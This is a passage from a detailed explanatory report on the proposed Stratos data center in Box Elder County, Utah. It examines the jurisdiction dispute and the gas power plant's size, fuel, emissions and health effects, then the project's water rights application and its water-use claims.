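Stratos is exempt because MIDA's rules replace the county's inside a project area. The county agreed to this in May and cannot reverse that consent by ordinance. The unfinished acreage cut therefore matters more than it did in June. If MIDA formally removed the 20,050 acres, the land would presumably return to county control and be subject to the new zoning and the ban on large data centers. As long as the land stays in the project area, O'Leary's company could still get exclusive rights to develop power plants and data centers there.

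The ban also doesn't cover cities and towns, which set their own rules, and a later commission could repeal the ordinance or consent to another MIDA project area. A developer could also sue. In Saline Township, Michigan, the township board and planning commission both voted against a data center, but construction began after the township settled a lawsuit by the developer and the landowners. The Box Elder ordinance is probably easier to defend than a vote against one project, because it applies to every large data center in the unincorporated county outside a MIDA project area.

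### MIDA's pause and possible state laws

MIDA's "pause" in July did not suspend any of the project's approvals. Suspending them would require a decision by MIDA's board, and there is no sign that the board has considered it. Board member Mark Shepherd said at a forum in Brigham City that opponents' wishes should be honored if their challenge proceeds, according to KSL's *Data center backer says foes' wishes should be honored*. He was speaking for himself, and MIDA is still defending the approvals in court.

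The Legislature has begun to consider statewide rules. In the Utah Senate's *President Adams Calls for 75% Reduction in Proposed Data Center Project Area* (2026), Adams listed three committees that were studying large developments between sessions:

- Natural Resources, Agriculture and Environment
- Economic Development and Workforce Services
- Public Utilities, Energy and Technology

State officials also wanted to define a "large" data center in law, according to an August headline in The Salt Lake Tribune. The definition would determine which projects any special rules on water, power or siting covered. A threshold as low as the county's 10 MW would include many ordinary data centers, while one of several hundred megawatts would cover only the largest campuses.

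Stratos would exceed any plausible threshold, but a new law might still exempt projects already approved. The development agreement protects O'Leary's company mainly against later changes in MIDA's own rules. Lawmakers have more power than MIDA to change the terms, although the company could argue in court that it had already secured the right to build. Lawmakers will take up the subject in the 2027 session without Adams, who may keep a role at MIDA, the Tribune reported in July.

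## The gas-fired power plant: size, fuel and emissions

The campus's effect on air and climate will depend mainly on the power plant O'Leary Digital builds for it, whatever rules the Legislature adopts in 2027. Gas will fuel at least the first phase, but the company has not chosen the equipment. Piston engines would burn nearly a third more gas than efficient turbines and, by one estimate, emit more than six times as much smog-forming pollution.

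### How large the plant would be

O'Leary Digital and Utah officials changed the planned capacity several times in 2026:

| When | Who | Planned generating capacity |
|---|---|---|
| February 17 | O'Leary Digital | 7.5 GW |
| April 22–24 | Paul Morris of MIDA | 3 GW at first, 9 GW in full |
| May | Governor Cox | First phase cut to 1.5 GW |
| June 4 | O'Leary Digital, in new drawings | 7.5 GW in six phases |
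| October 1 | Paul Palandjian and others involved | 1.5 GW at first, up to 9 GW in the long term |
| October 15 | O'Leary Digital's subsidiary, in its water filing | 7.5 GW |

In April, Tom's Hardware put the first phase at about 3 GW. WyoFile, a Wyoming news site, reported that Cox later announced the developers had agreed to halve it. The plan returned to 7.5 GW in June, but on October 1 KSL still reported a possible long-term total of 9 GW.

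The June drawings show a first phase with a 1 GW gas plant and a 500 MW data center, according to Roth. The two figures add up to the 1.5 GW that Cox announced, perhaps by coincidence. If Cox's figure is that sum, it counts the same electricity twice, because the plant feeds the data center. The drawings suggest that the developer wants generating capacity of about twice the data center's capacity. Some of the extra would run the cooling equipment, and some would stand by in case other units failed. A campus without a grid connection needs a large reserve, so the completed plant's average output could be well below 7.5 GW.

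The developer's agreement with MIDA requires 3 GW of generating capacity by April 2031. With the smaller first phase, the developer would have to finish a second phase of the same size by then or renegotiate.

### Why comparisons with Utah's electricity use differ

At full output, a 9 GW plant would generate 2.25 times Utah's average demand of about 4 GW. A resident's online briefing, jlr1980 (2026), gives 2.8 times because it uses an average of 3.2 GW. That lower average probably comes from the utility PacifiCorp's Utah sales of 27.7 TWh a year (Ubergizmo, 2026), which average 3.2 GW but exclude customers of city utilities and cooperatives. The 4 GW average is therefore the better comparison for the whole state.

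Utah Clean Energy's *Estimated Emissions and Water Consumption from the Proposed Stratos Data Center* compares the plant with the state's peak demand, which makes the campus look smaller than a comparison with average demand would. Utah Clean Energy is a nonprofit that campaigns for renewable power, and its analysis is the most detailed public estimate of the plant's emissions.

All these comparisons treat capacity as if it were output. If the 7.5 GW plant ran at half its capacity on average, it would produce 33 TWh a year, slightly less than the roughly 35 TWh the state uses.

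### Fifteen blocks and eleven clusters

The October water filing divides the power plant into fifteen 500 MW blocks and the data center into eleven clusters, KSL reported. Gensler's master plan from earlier in the year had six clusters with 60 buildings, according to Dezeen. That is 125 MW of generating capacity per building. O'Leary Digital has not explained why the number of clusters nearly doubled, though a larger number of smaller clusters would be easier to rent to several tenants.

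Building the plant in blocks suits a project that has no tenant yet. Three blocks would make up the 1.5 GW first phase, and six would satisfy the agreement with MIDA. The developer could add the rest as customers signed, which Palandjian told Dezeen would take more than a decade. Fifteen blocks do not divide evenly among eleven clusters, so the campus would probably need its own high-voltage network to share power among them.

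The finished plant would be very large even by international standards. Siemens' *The Egypt Megaproject* describes three combined-cycle plants of 4.8 GW each, which the company built to raise Egypt's generating capacity by 45 percent. The Utah plant would be more than 50 percent larger than any of them.

### Turbines or engines

A combined-cycle plant gets electricity from the same fuel twice. A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot, expanding mixture to spin a generator. The exhaust is still hot enough to boil water, so the plant uses it to make steam that drives a second turbine. A condenser then turns the steam back into water for reuse. Such a plant converts around 55 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity, and the newest convert somewhat more.

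A reciprocating engine works much like a car engine. Pistons compress gas and air in cylinders, the mixture ignites, and the expanding gas pushes the pistons, which turn a shaft connected to a generator. Each engine produces 1 to 23 MW, according to a 2011 paper by the Finnish engine maker Wärtsilä, so a large power plant needs many of them. An efficiency of 42 percent is a reasonable working figure for engines alone.

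KSL reported that O'Leary Digital's subsidiary describes the plant as combined-cycle in one part of the October filing and reciprocating-engine in another. These terms usually refer to different kinds of plant, with different fuel needs and emissions.

A hybrid plant would fit both descriptions. Wärtsilä sells a 500 MW plant, the same size as one Stratos block, in which 24 engines also supply heat to a steam turbine. According to Wärtsilä (2017), the turbine raises output by almost 10 percent, which would lift an engine plant's efficiency from 42 percent to about 46 percent. Fifteen such blocks would contain 360 engines. The filing may describe a plant of this kind, or its drafters may have mixed text from two versions of the design. Later in October, O'Leary's side still said it had not selected the equipment.

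Engines look more likely for the first phase, mainly because they are available sooner. Utah Clean Energy estimated in spring 2026 that buyers would wait five to seven years for combined-cycle turbines but could get engines immediately. Turbines ordered then would arrive between 2031 and 2033, but the developer's deadline for 3 GW is April 2031. Engines also suit the site. Wärtsilä advertises that its engines maintain full output at high altitude and in hot, dry air, where gas turbines lose power, and that their radiators need very little water. The filing's small water request also suggests engines, although a combined-cycle plant with air-cooled condensers could also use little water.

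Turbines would be cheaper than engines over decades of use. Utah Clean Energy puts the lifetime cost of electricity at about $100 per megawatt-hour from a combined-cycle plant and $120 from engines. At 65.7 TWh a year, the difference is $1.3 billion annually. The developer might therefore start with engines and switch to turbines for later blocks.

### Whether the Ruby Pipeline has enough gas

A 7.5 GW plant running continuously delivers 180 gigawatt-hours a day, or 614 billion British thermal units (Btu) at 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour. To produce that much electricity, it would need 1,117 billion Btu of fuel a day at 55 percent efficiency, or 1,462 billion at 42 percent. A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu, so the plant would burn about 1.1 billion cubic feet a day at the higher efficiency or 1.4 billion at the lower.

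| Capacity, running continuously | Gas per day at 55% efficiency | Gas per day at 42% efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 0.22 billion cubic feet | 0.28 billion cubic feet |
| 3 GW | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| 7.5 GW | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| 9 GW | 1.29 | 1.69 |

The Ruby Pipeline carries gas from the Opal hub in Wyoming to Malin, Oregon. Federal regulators approved it for service in July 2011 with an initial design capacity of up to 1.5 billion cubic feet a day, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Ruby natural gas pipeline begins service today* (2011). The full campus would use 72 percent of that capacity with combined-cycle turbines or 94 percent with engines alone. Nine gigawatts of engines would need more gas than the pipeline can carry.

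Other customers already use part of the pipeline's capacity. When the pipeline opened, 12 customers had reserved about 1.1 million dekatherms a day, WyoFile reported from bankruptcy records. A dekatherm is a million Btu, so that is almost exactly what 7.5 GW of combined-cycle turbines would burn in a day. Most of the contracts expired in July 2021, and by March 2022 customers had about 40 percent of the capacity under contract. The pipeline's owner filed for bankruptcy that year, and Tallgrass Energy then bought the line for $282.5 million.

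Austin Pritchett, a co-founder of West GenCo, told county commissioners on April 27 that the campus would use pipeline capacity nobody had under contract. The 2022 figures make that credible for the early phases. With 40 percent of the capacity under contract, about 0.9 billion cubic feet a day would be free, enough for roughly 6.3 GW of combined-cycle turbines or 4.8 GW of engines, but not for the whole campus. Tallgrass may have signed new customers since 2022. Interstate pipelines must publish an index of their firm customers every quarter, so anyone can check the claim before the developer signs a contract.

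Tallgrass could expand the line. Oil&Gas Advancement's *Ruby Pipeline Project, United States of America* gives a possible capacity of 2 billion cubic feet a day, which would be just enough to supply 7.5 GW of engines and the customers the line had in 2022. An expansion would require money and federal approval, and neither O'Leary Digital nor Tallgrass appears to have announced one.

Relying on a single pipeline is also risky for a campus with no grid connection. A failed compressor or a winter shortage could shut down the power plant and the data centers together, unless the site stored another fuel. In *The Stratos Project*, a list of questions, the air quality group Breathe Utah asks how much more pollution the project would cause if it ran on diesel until the gas plant was ready. The group also asks whether the gas would come from Utah, Wyoming or elsewhere.

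### Household energy bills

The Utah Governor's Office has promised that power bills will not rise, and that promise is sound as far as the grid is concerned. According to Utah State University's *High-Tech Growth Can Save Both Utahns’ Wallets and their Lungs*, the campus would not need new public power lines, and Utah's Senate Bill 132 lets large customers build private systems if they pay the full cost of their power.

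The campus could raise the price of gas for other customers. Vladimir Dvorkin, a professor at the University of Michigan who studies data centers and power grids, told WyoFile that Rocky Mountain Power's gas plants draw on the same supply network around Opal. If the campus bought a lot of gas there, the price could rise, and the utility could pass the increase on to its customers. Heating bills could rise for the same reason, in Utah and in the states farther along the pipeline. Pritchett had said that using spare pipeline capacity should not raise rates, but that capacity does not guarantee there will be enough extra gas to fill it.

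Utah Clean Energy estimated that a 9 GW combined-cycle plant would burn 448 billion cubic feet of natural gas a year, about one and a half times what all of Utah's homes, businesses and power plants use now. At 7.5 GW, the plant would use 1.3 to 1.7 times the state's current total. That is only about 1 percent of national gas production, so producers could probably meet the demand in time, especially if the campus grew slowly.

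Dvorkin said the effect would depend on future production, the terms of the gas contracts and how much gas the plant burned. Long-term contracts would give producers a reason to drill more wells, while a developer that bought gas on the daily market would compete directly with utilities during cold spells. Moving more gas through the pipeline could also help its other customers by spreading the fixed costs more widely.

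No public estimate of the price increase appears to exist. A household that burns 80,000 cubic feet of gas a year would pay $40 more a year for each 50-cent rise in the price per thousand cubic feet, not counting any change in its electricity bill. Officials could accurately promise no direct effect on power bills, but they have no basis yet for ruling out an indirect one.

Morris argued that the campus could give Utah a backup power supply, according to Axios' *3 things to know about Utah's massive proposed data center* (2026). It could do that only if it were connected to the grid, and regulators would then have to decide who paid for the connection.

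### Carbon dioxide and the 50 percent claim

Burning gas releases about 53 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu in any type of generator, so a less efficient plant emits more only because it needs more fuel. Utah emitted about 55 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2023.

| Capacity, running continuously | Combined-cycle at 55% | Engines at 42% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 GW | 4.3 million tons (8% of Utah's total) | 5.7 million tons (10%) |
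| 7.5 GW | 21.6 million tons (39%) | 28.3 million tons (51%) |
| 9 GW | 26.0 million tons (47%) | 34.0 million tons (62%) |

The claim that the project would raise Utah's emissions by half dates from April, when the plan was for 9 GW. Kevin Perry, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Utah, gave an upper estimate of 34 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, which assumes the plant runs continuously (Cabrera, *Massive data center could increase Utah’s carbon emissions by 50%*). The physicist Robert Davies also estimated an increase of about 50 percent, but for all greenhouse gases, according to Axios.

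The April estimate of a 50 percent increase was fair for a 9 GW plant running nonstop, and a little low if the plant used engines. For the 7.5 GW now planned, the increase would reach 50 percent only if the plant used engines and ran them at full output all year. At 80 percent of full output, it would be 31 percent with turbines and 41 percent with engines. If half the capacity stood in reserve, as the June drawings suggest, it would be 20 to 26 percent. Even that would be a huge increase from one site, but critics who still use the April figure should say that it assumes a larger plant.

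Logan Mitchell, a climate scientist at Utah Clean Energy, gave Grist a higher estimate of 35 million tons, or 64 percent of Utah's total. His organization's published analysis gives 55 percent for combined-cycle turbines and 75 percent for engines, both at 9 GW. The turbine figure looks too high, because burning the 448 billion cubic feet of gas in the same analysis would release only about 25 million metric tons, or 45 percent. The engine figure implies an efficiency of about 35 percent, which is low for new engines. Utah Clean Energy scaled it up from another Utah data center's air permit, and permits usually set an upper limit on what a plant may emit.

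None of these estimates includes leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas and a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. If 1 percent of the gas escaped between the well and the plant, the project's warming effect would be about a tenth greater measured over a century and more than a quarter greater measured over 20 years. Some of those leaks would occur in Wyoming and would not count toward Utah's emissions.

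### Nitrogen oxides, ozone and health

Nitrogen oxides form when combustion heats the nitrogen and oxygen in air. In summer sunlight they react with other pollutants to make ozone, which irritates the lungs. In winter they help form fine particles, which collect in Utah's valleys during temperature inversions.

The choice of equipment affects nitrogen oxide emissions far more than carbon dioxide emissions. Utah Clean Energy estimated that 9 GW of combined-cycle turbines would emit 1,857 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, while engines would emit 12,000 tons. Scaled to 7.5 GW, those estimates fall to about 1,550 and 10,000 tons. The lower 9 GW estimate is about five times what all industry in Box Elder County emitted in 2020, and the higher one is roughly double the industrial emissions of Salt Lake County.

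Kevin Perry was less worried about air quality than about climate. He thought a plant with the best pollution controls would add a little over 1 percent to the state's nitrogen oxide emissions and 2 to 3 percent to its fine particle emissions. He said tall smokestacks would dilute the pollution, so he did not expect significant local effects. His nitrogen oxide figure seems to be for a plant with turbines. If so, a plant with engines would increase the state's nitrogen oxide emissions by around 7 percent, based on Utah Clean Energy's estimate.

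In late October, EmPower Analytics Group published a study of the plant's health effects, commissioned by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Walke (2026) presented it for the council in *Stratos Data Center Will Emit Air Pollution that’s Linked to Premature Deaths*. The study estimated 5 to 45 additional premature deaths a year and health costs of up to $690 million, according to KSL's *Study projects health impacts from proposed data center; O'Leary's team disputes findings*. The lower-emission case assumed a combined-cycle plant, and the higher-emission case assumed engines. Mitchell, who worked on the project with the council, said the pollution would spread across northern Utah and into Idaho, Wyoming and Colorado.

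This does not necessarily contradict Perry. Dilution makes the air near the plant safer, but a slight increase in fine particles across a region of several million people can still cause some deaths. O'Leary's team rejected the findings because the study assumed equipment that the developer had not selected. That is a good reason not to treat 45 deaths as a forecast, but the study is still useful because both technologies appear in the developer's water filing. The company could narrow the range considerably by committing to turbines or to strict emission limits for its engines.

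### Waste heat

Almost all the energy in the gas would end up as heat in Hansel Valley. The power plant would release some of it directly, and the data centers would release the rest, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. With the plant at its full output of 7.5 GW, the total would be 13.6 GW of heat at 55 percent efficiency and 17.9 GW at 42 percent. Spread over the 10,000 acres planned for the data center, the lower figure comes to about 340 watts per square meter, compared with roughly 200 from sunlight, averaged over day and night.

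A Utah State University professor warned in May that the project could raise nighttime temperatures by 20 degrees or more (Knox, 2026, *Critics call for more details about Stratos data center*). Its backers and Governor Cox rejected the estimate. Environmental scientist Ben Abbott asked why the developers had not released their own figures.

The warming would depend heavily on the weather, as a simple calculation shows. If the heat mixed into air 10 kilometers wide and 100 meters deep, moving at 2 meters per second, as it might on a calm night, that air would warm by about 12 degrees Fahrenheit in the turbine case and 15 in the engine case. On a breezy afternoon, with a layer 1,000 meters deep moving twice as fast, the warming would be less than 1 degree.

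An increase of 20 degrees is therefore possible on very still nights at full output, but it is not a reasonable estimate of the average increase. The calculation also overestimates the warming near the ground, because hot exhaust rises. A proper estimate would need a weather model of the valley, including its ranches and the springs near the lake.

O'Leary agreed in June to use heat-capture technology. One example is the steam turbine in a combined-cycle plant, which would reduce the total heat released because the plant would burn less gas for the same electricity. Using waste heat to warm greenhouses or buildings would save fuel elsewhere, but most of the heat would still end up in the valley.

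### The air permit

In KSL's *Experts worry state regulations won't do enough to protect public*, Tim Davis, who heads Utah's Department of Environmental Quality, explained that O'Leary Digital must measure the existing air at the site for a year before it can apply to the state's Division of Air Quality for an air permit. The studies must also show that the plant's emissions would not drift into the Wasatch Front, the urban corridor around Salt Lake City.

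After receiving the application, state engineers review the predicted emissions and require the best available pollution controls. Davis told KVNU that he was already planning a public hearing on the draft permit because he felt sure someone would ask for one. If comments led to major changes, the department could open a second comment period.

The plant's location makes air permitting easier. Much of the Wasatch Front still exceeds the federal ozone standard, and a large new source there would normally have to pay for pollution cuts elsewhere to offset its own emissions. Hansel Valley lies outside that area, so the offset requirement would not normally apply. The developer would still have to meet the rules for major sources. At Utah Clean Energy's emission rates, even the 1.5 GW first phase would emit about 310 tons of nitrogen oxides a year with turbines or 2,000 with engines, above the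 usual federal threshold of 250 tons.

Moench, the president of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, argues that the federal standards lag behind medical research and that no amount of air pollution is safe. Regulators can enforce only existing standards, so the plant could comply with its permit and still cause some of the deaths estimated in the EmPower study.

By early December the developer did not appear to have filed a notice of intent, which begins the state's review. In October, Palandjian told KSL that environmental studies were under way, but it is unclear whether they included the required year of monitoring. If monitoring began that month, the developer could apply in October 2027 at the earliest. Cox has said permitting takes about a year, so approval might come in late 2028. That would leave around two and a half years to build 3 GW before the April 2031 deadline.

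A proposed federal rule could give the developer more time. Utah Physicians for Healthy Environment's *Box Elder County is Facing One of the Worst Proposals* (2026) warned that the rule would let builders begin construction before they had an air permit. Starting early would be risky because regulators could still require different equipment. It would also pressure them to approve a partly built plant.

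### Sources other than gas

Cox told The Salt Lake Tribune in May that only the first phase should run on gas and that nuclear, geothermal and solar power should supply the later phases. According to KVNU, he later announced that the developer would "pursue the deployment" of renewable energy, storage, nuclear power or other low-emission sources alongside gas. The wording sets no amount or date, and the developer could satisfy it by studying a reactor and deciding not to build one.

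O'Leary wrote on X in May that solar, wind and batteries could supply "a percentage" of the power, and that batteries were ten times more efficient than five years earlier. Batteries have become much cheaper, but a tenfold gain in efficiency is impossible because they already returned more than 80 percent of the energy put into them five years earlier.

The only non-gas source with a published size is a 3,000-acre solar array in Gensler's master plan. At about 6 acres per megawatt, the array would have a capacity of 500 MW, but nights, clouds and winter would reduce its average output over a year to about 135 MW, less than 2 percent of 7.5 GW. Supplying the whole campus with solar power would require about 165,000 acres of panels, four times the private land MIDA approved, and enough batteries to run the campus overnight.

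Nuclear and geothermal plants take up much less land and run day and night, so they would suit the later phases better. Neither would be quick to build at this scale, and O'Leary Digital has not named a supplier for either. The October filing seems to leave little room for them, since its fifteen blocks already total the full 7.5 GW. The developer may have included every block so that its water request would cover the largest gas plant it might build. If it intends to replace some of the blocks, it could make the promise firmer by seeking an air permit for only the first phase.

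## The application for water

The choice between turbines and engines also affects how much water the campus needs. O'Leary Digital does not yet have the right to use any, and has asked the State Engineer, Teresa Wilhelmsen, to let it take over a ranch's irrigation water. Much of the dispute is about how much water the campus would consume and how much the ranch consumes now, both of which are hard for outsiders to check.

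### Diversion, depletion and the State Engineer's test

Diversion is all the water a user takes from a stream, spring or well. Depletion is the part that does not return, usually because it evaporates or plants absorb it. If a rancher diverts 100 acre-feet and the fields lose 60 to the air, the depletion is 60, and the other 40 drain back to the stream or soak into the ground. Depletion matters most to the Great Salt Lake, which receives only what upstream users leave. A neighbor just downstream of the ranch's ditch may care as much about the diversion.

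Other users already hold rights to almost all the surface water in this part of Utah. A newcomer normally has to buy an existing right and then file a change application. Wilhelmsen must approve the change if there is "reason to believe" it meets the conditions in state law, which the Legislature amended this year in Utah Legislature's *Water Rights Amendments* (2026), better known as H.B. 60:

- The new use would not impair existing water rights.
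- The plan is physically and economically feasible.
- The plan would not harm the public welfare.
- The applicant can afford to complete the proposed works.
- The applicant filed in good faith and not for speculation or monopoly.

The applicant has to persuade her on each point, even if nobody objects. The Utah Supreme Court established this in *Searle v. Milburn Irrigation Company* (2006), according to *Protest of Change Application a54385* (2026) by FRIENDS of Great Salt Lake, a conservation group that opposes the project. But "reason to believe" is a much lower standard than proof, and Wilhelmsen cannot refuse an application that meets the conditions just because it is unpopular. She can approve an application for only part of the water, or limit how much the new user may deplete.

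### The spring applications and a new law

Bar H Ranch filed the first application in March, seeking to transfer 1,900 acre-feet of water a year from Salt Wells Spring Stream to the project, "primarily for power generation", as quoted in KSL's *Box Elder data center organizers withdraw water rights application, nulling protest letters*. Opponents filed about 3,900 protests in roughly a month, according to the Daily Herald's *Company withdraws its bid for data center water*. They paid the state $15 per protest, or about $58,500 in total.

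The ranch then withdrew the application. The paperwork took three days, so news reports give different dates. Logan Riley, the ranch's water consultant, emailed the withdrawal form on the evening of May 5 and copied two people at West GenCo. The next day he explained that the ranch was withdrawing "in light of the County's action on Monday" and would resubmit with more evidence of feasibility, according to Bar H Ranch's *Notice of Application Withdrawal* (2026). Wilhelmsen canceled the application on May 7. The copied emails are among the few public signs that West GenCo was doing the permitting work O'Leary Digital had assigned it.

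The withdrawal voided the protests, and the state did not refund the fees. A second ranch, Murray Hollow, had applied on April 28 to transfer about 11 acre-feet of domestic and livestock water, The Salt Lake Tribune reported. Hundreds of people protested that request within hours of its publication, according to KSL's *Formal protests start to pour in*. The developer's side later withdrew that request too.

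H.B. 60 took effect on May 6, during this process. Under the old law, the State Engineer could refuse a change that interfered with a more beneficial use of the water, or that unreasonably affected recreation or the natural stream environment. The Legislature removed those grounds and narrowed the public welfare test to effects on the beneficial use, quantity, quality or availability of water, plus anything another statute specifically requires. Wilhelmsen also may not reject an application over harm that another agency is better placed to handle. Complaints about air pollution, waste heat or the secrecy of the spring negotiations therefore do not affect her decision, although many of the spring protests raised such issues.

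Opponents disagree about how much they lost under the new law. Zach Frankel of the Utah Rivers Council told Axios' *New Utah law limits opposition to massive data center proposal* (2026) that the state's water leaders wanted to make new uses easier to approve. Rob Dubuc, general counsel of FRIENDS, said in the Daily Herald's *Data center new water rights law gives less weight to pushback* that the law did not hinder his group, which usually relies on provisions that are still intact. Dubuc is probably right about groups with lawyers and hydrologists, but residents who simply think the project is bad for Utah have lost more.

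The ranch's stated reason for withdrawing was unrelated to H.B. 60, and no evidence has emerged that it was waiting for the law. But withdrawing and filing again helped the developer by removing doubt about which standard applied. Axios found it unclear whether the old standard would have applied to the March application, since Wilhelmsen would have decided it after May 6.

### The October plan

An O'Leary Digital subsidiary filed the new application on October 15, and protests began within hours. The request is smaller than the spring ones and much more detailed, with an engineering report attached. The main figures come from Banta (2026), in *Kevin O’Leary again claims his data center project will send more water*:

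| | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|
| Most that Bar H Ranch may divert now | 1,712 |
| Campus diversion at full size | 1,215 |
| Water the campus would return | 229 |
| Campus depletion | 987 |

The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding. Five environmental groups said in a press release that the campus would divert 1,712 acre-feet. O'Leary Digital's Paul Palandjian replied that this figure was the cap on the ranch's present right, KSL reported. He is correct, but the company is applying to change the whole right. Unless Wilhelmsen sets a lower limit, the company might later argue that it is allowed to divert more than 1,215 acre-feet.

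According to KSL, the company expects to recover 90 percent of the water in its systems and replace the other 10 percent with fresh water. Running the same water through the equipment many times reduces how much the campus has to divert, but most of the diverted water would still evaporate. By the company's figures, only 19 percent would return to the environment.

The company also proposes a pipeline, about 2.5 miles long, to carry unused water and return flows toward the downstream edge of the ranch. If the stream supplied the full 1,712 acre-feet, about 725 would remain for the pipeline after the campus took its share. This is the first indication of how much "excess" water O'Leary might have been promising the lake in June. But the pipeline would end on the ranch, and the company acknowledges in its application that it does not know how much of the water would reach the lake.

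The developer may apply for more water. In July, the project's backers were seeking rights to more than 13,000 acre-feet attached to the land they were buying, Knox reported. The October application covers about 13 percent of that. The developer may not intend to use every right it buys with the land, and Austin Pritchett of West GenCo told the county in April that the project would need only a very small fraction. But a limit on the Bar H water would not stop the company from applying to use another right.

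### "A large office complex"

In its May FAQ, the Utah Governor's Office said the campus would need about as much water as a large office complex, mostly for restrooms, sinks and employee facilities. It said the cooling system would need water only for an initial fill and minor maintenance, with "no continuous water draw". O'Leary Digital's representatives had put the project's use at 24 acre-feet, according to *Protest of Change Application a54385*, which Scott Lake (2026) filed for the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group.

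The October depletion figure is 987 acre-feet, 41 times as large. An office worker uses roughly 15 gallons a day, so 24 acre-feet would supply about 1,400 workers, which fits a large office complex. The October figure would supply nearly 59,000, more than twice the number who work at the Pentagon. The 4,850 employees in the application would need only about 80 acre-feet. Almost all the rest must be for the power plant, the data centers and the grounds.

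The FAQ's estimate may be low because it covers only the data centers' cooling and leaves out the power plant, but the Governor's Office applied it to "the campus". The FAQ also mentions the March application, which had already stated that most of the water was for generating power.

The term "closed-loop" cooling may have added to the confusion. In a closed loop, liquid carries heat away from the chips through sealed pipes and returns to collect more. The loop itself loses almost no liquid, but it can release its heat through either a dry cooler, which blows air over the pipes and evaporates no water, or a cooling tower, which evaporates a great deal. The FAQ specified dry cooling for the data centers, so the state should make sure the final design includes it.

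### Whether 4.9 gallons is possible

At full output all year, the plant would generate 65.7 terawatt-hours, or 65.7 million megawatt-hours. The campus's depletion works out as follows:

987 acre-feet × 325,851 gallons = 321.6 million gallons

321.6 million gallons ÷ 65.7 million megawatt-hours = 4.9 gallons per megawatt-hour

The calculation gives about 881,000 gallons a day, which agrees with Palandjian's statement to KSL two weeks before the filing that the campus would consume under 900,000.

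The ecologist Ben Abbott objected that such a plant would be 10 to 100 times more water-efficient than the best plants operating today, according to KSL. Published figures support him only if the comparison is with wet-cooled plants. Macknick and colleagues reviewed the literature on power plants' water use for the National Renewable Energy Laboratory in 2011. The table gives their median consumption rate for each kind of gas plant, with the range in brackets, and the water a Stratos-sized plant would consume at that rate.

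| | Gallons per megawatt-hour | Acre-feet a year at 65.7 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle, wet cooling towers | 198 (130–300) | 39,900 (26,200–60,500) |
| Combined-cycle, dry cooling | 2 (0–4) | 400 (0–800) |
| Stratos, power plant and data centers | 4.9 | 987 |

The Stratos figure is about 40 times better than the median for wet-cooled plants, well inside Abbott's range. It is worse than the median for dry-cooled plants, which have operated for decades. Piston engines with radiators also lose very little water. The claim is therefore physically possible for either type of plant if the developer avoids cooling towers.

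The report in May that the campus could use up to 50,000 acre-feet of water was probably based on wet cooling, since a 9 GW plant with cooling towers would consume about 48,000 acre-feet at the median rate.

The physicist Robert Davies was also skeptical in April. He calculated that the water claimed for a 3 GW facility would make it 97 percent more efficient than the best gas plant he could find. If he was testing the claim of 24 acre-feet at full output, his comparison plant used about 10 gallons per megawatt-hour. The October figure is about half that rate, which is much easier to believe.

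Abbott still has a point, because the 987 acre-feet must cover the data centers too. A dry-cooled combined-cycle plant and the employees would use nearly 500 acre-feet, leaving about 500 for cooling chips, controlling emissions, cleaning equipment and watering the grounds. Many data centers cool by evaporation, and an often-quoted industry average is 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, one gigawatt of computing would evaporate about 12,800 acre-feet a year. The company could stay within its figure only by using dry cooling almost everywhere.

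Dry cooling also has drawbacks. The fans use electricity, and air coolers work worst on hot afternoons, when operators may be tempted to spray water on them. Dry-cooled plants therefore tend to burn a little more gas for the same output. The developer had not chosen its generating equipment when it filed, so the water estimate is a target for a design that does not exist yet. If the plant averaged half its capacity but the campus consumed the same amount of water, the ratio would rise to 9.8 gallons.

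If Wilhelmsen capped depletion at 987 acre-feet and required meters, the lake would be protected even if the estimate proved too optimistic, because the company would then have to improve its cooling, generate less power or buy more water. Palandjian has promised that the meter readings will be published every year under Utah's new data center water transparency law. But Knox reported that the state will publish only combined figures and that companies can claim confidentiality. Anyone who wants to check this campus's use will have to rely on O'Leary Digital to keep its promise, unless the state makes publication a condition of the water right.

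### How much water the ranch uses now

O'Leary Digital claims that the project is "almost certain" to increase flows to downstream users and the lake. This is true only if the ranch now consumes more water than the campus would, or if the pipeline saves enough to make up the difference. The company says the campus would consume less. But the 1,712 acre-feet is a legal maximum for diversion, and the effect on the lake depends on how much the ranch actually diverts and how much of that evaporates.

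Before any savings from the pipeline, the ranch would have to deplete these shares of its water for the campus to break even:

| What the ranch diverts in practice | Share it must deplete |
|---|---|
| 1,712 acre-feet | 58% |
| 1,400 acre-feet | 70% |
| 1,215 acre-feet | 81% |
| 987 acre-feet | 100% |

If the ranch takes its full allowance and depletes 75 percent of it, as an efficient sprinkler system might, the project would reduce depletion by about 300 acre-feet a year. If the ranch floods its fields and depletes only half, the project would increase depletion by about 130 acre-feet a year. Both are plausible, and satellite estimates of evaporation from the fields could help determine which is closer to actual use.

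Palandjian says very little irrigation water leaves the ranch, and that the pipeline would deliver water closer to the lake instead of losing it "on the flat". FRIENDS of Great Salt Lake argued in April that a farm on the lake's shore must return a significant part of what it diverts. The group's *File a protest against the Box Elder data center water rights application* (2026) says there is still no reason to believe that flows to the lake would rise.

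Some of the water now "lost" on the flat probably supports wetland plants and shallow groundwater before it evaporates, so a pipeline that helped the lake could dry out habitat along the way. The state would need to study this before counting the pipeline as a pure gain.

The ranch may also have stopped using some of its right. In the spring, FRIENDS and Scott Lake pointed to a state satellite map that showed no sign of irrigation on the land attached to right number 13-4148. The October application concerns a different right, number 13-2, according to the Utah Division of Water Rights' *a55167 CHPrint* (2026), so opponents would need new evidence.

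Such evidence could help them because, if a user leaves part of a water right unused for seven consecutive years, the law generally presumes that reviving that part through a change would reduce the water available to others. The applicant can rebut this presumption. Wilhelmsen may consider it only if a protester identifies a water right of its own that the change would harm, or if she notifies the applicant within 90 days of the filing, by January 13, 2027. Environmental groups often own no water rights, so they may need a farmer, a canal company or a state agency to raise the issue.

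### Year-round use of a seasonal right

Earthjustice, a nonprofit law firm, filed a protest on December 1 for five groups:

- Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment
- The Center for Biological Diversity
- American Bird Conservancy
- The Sierra Club
- The Utah Rivers Council

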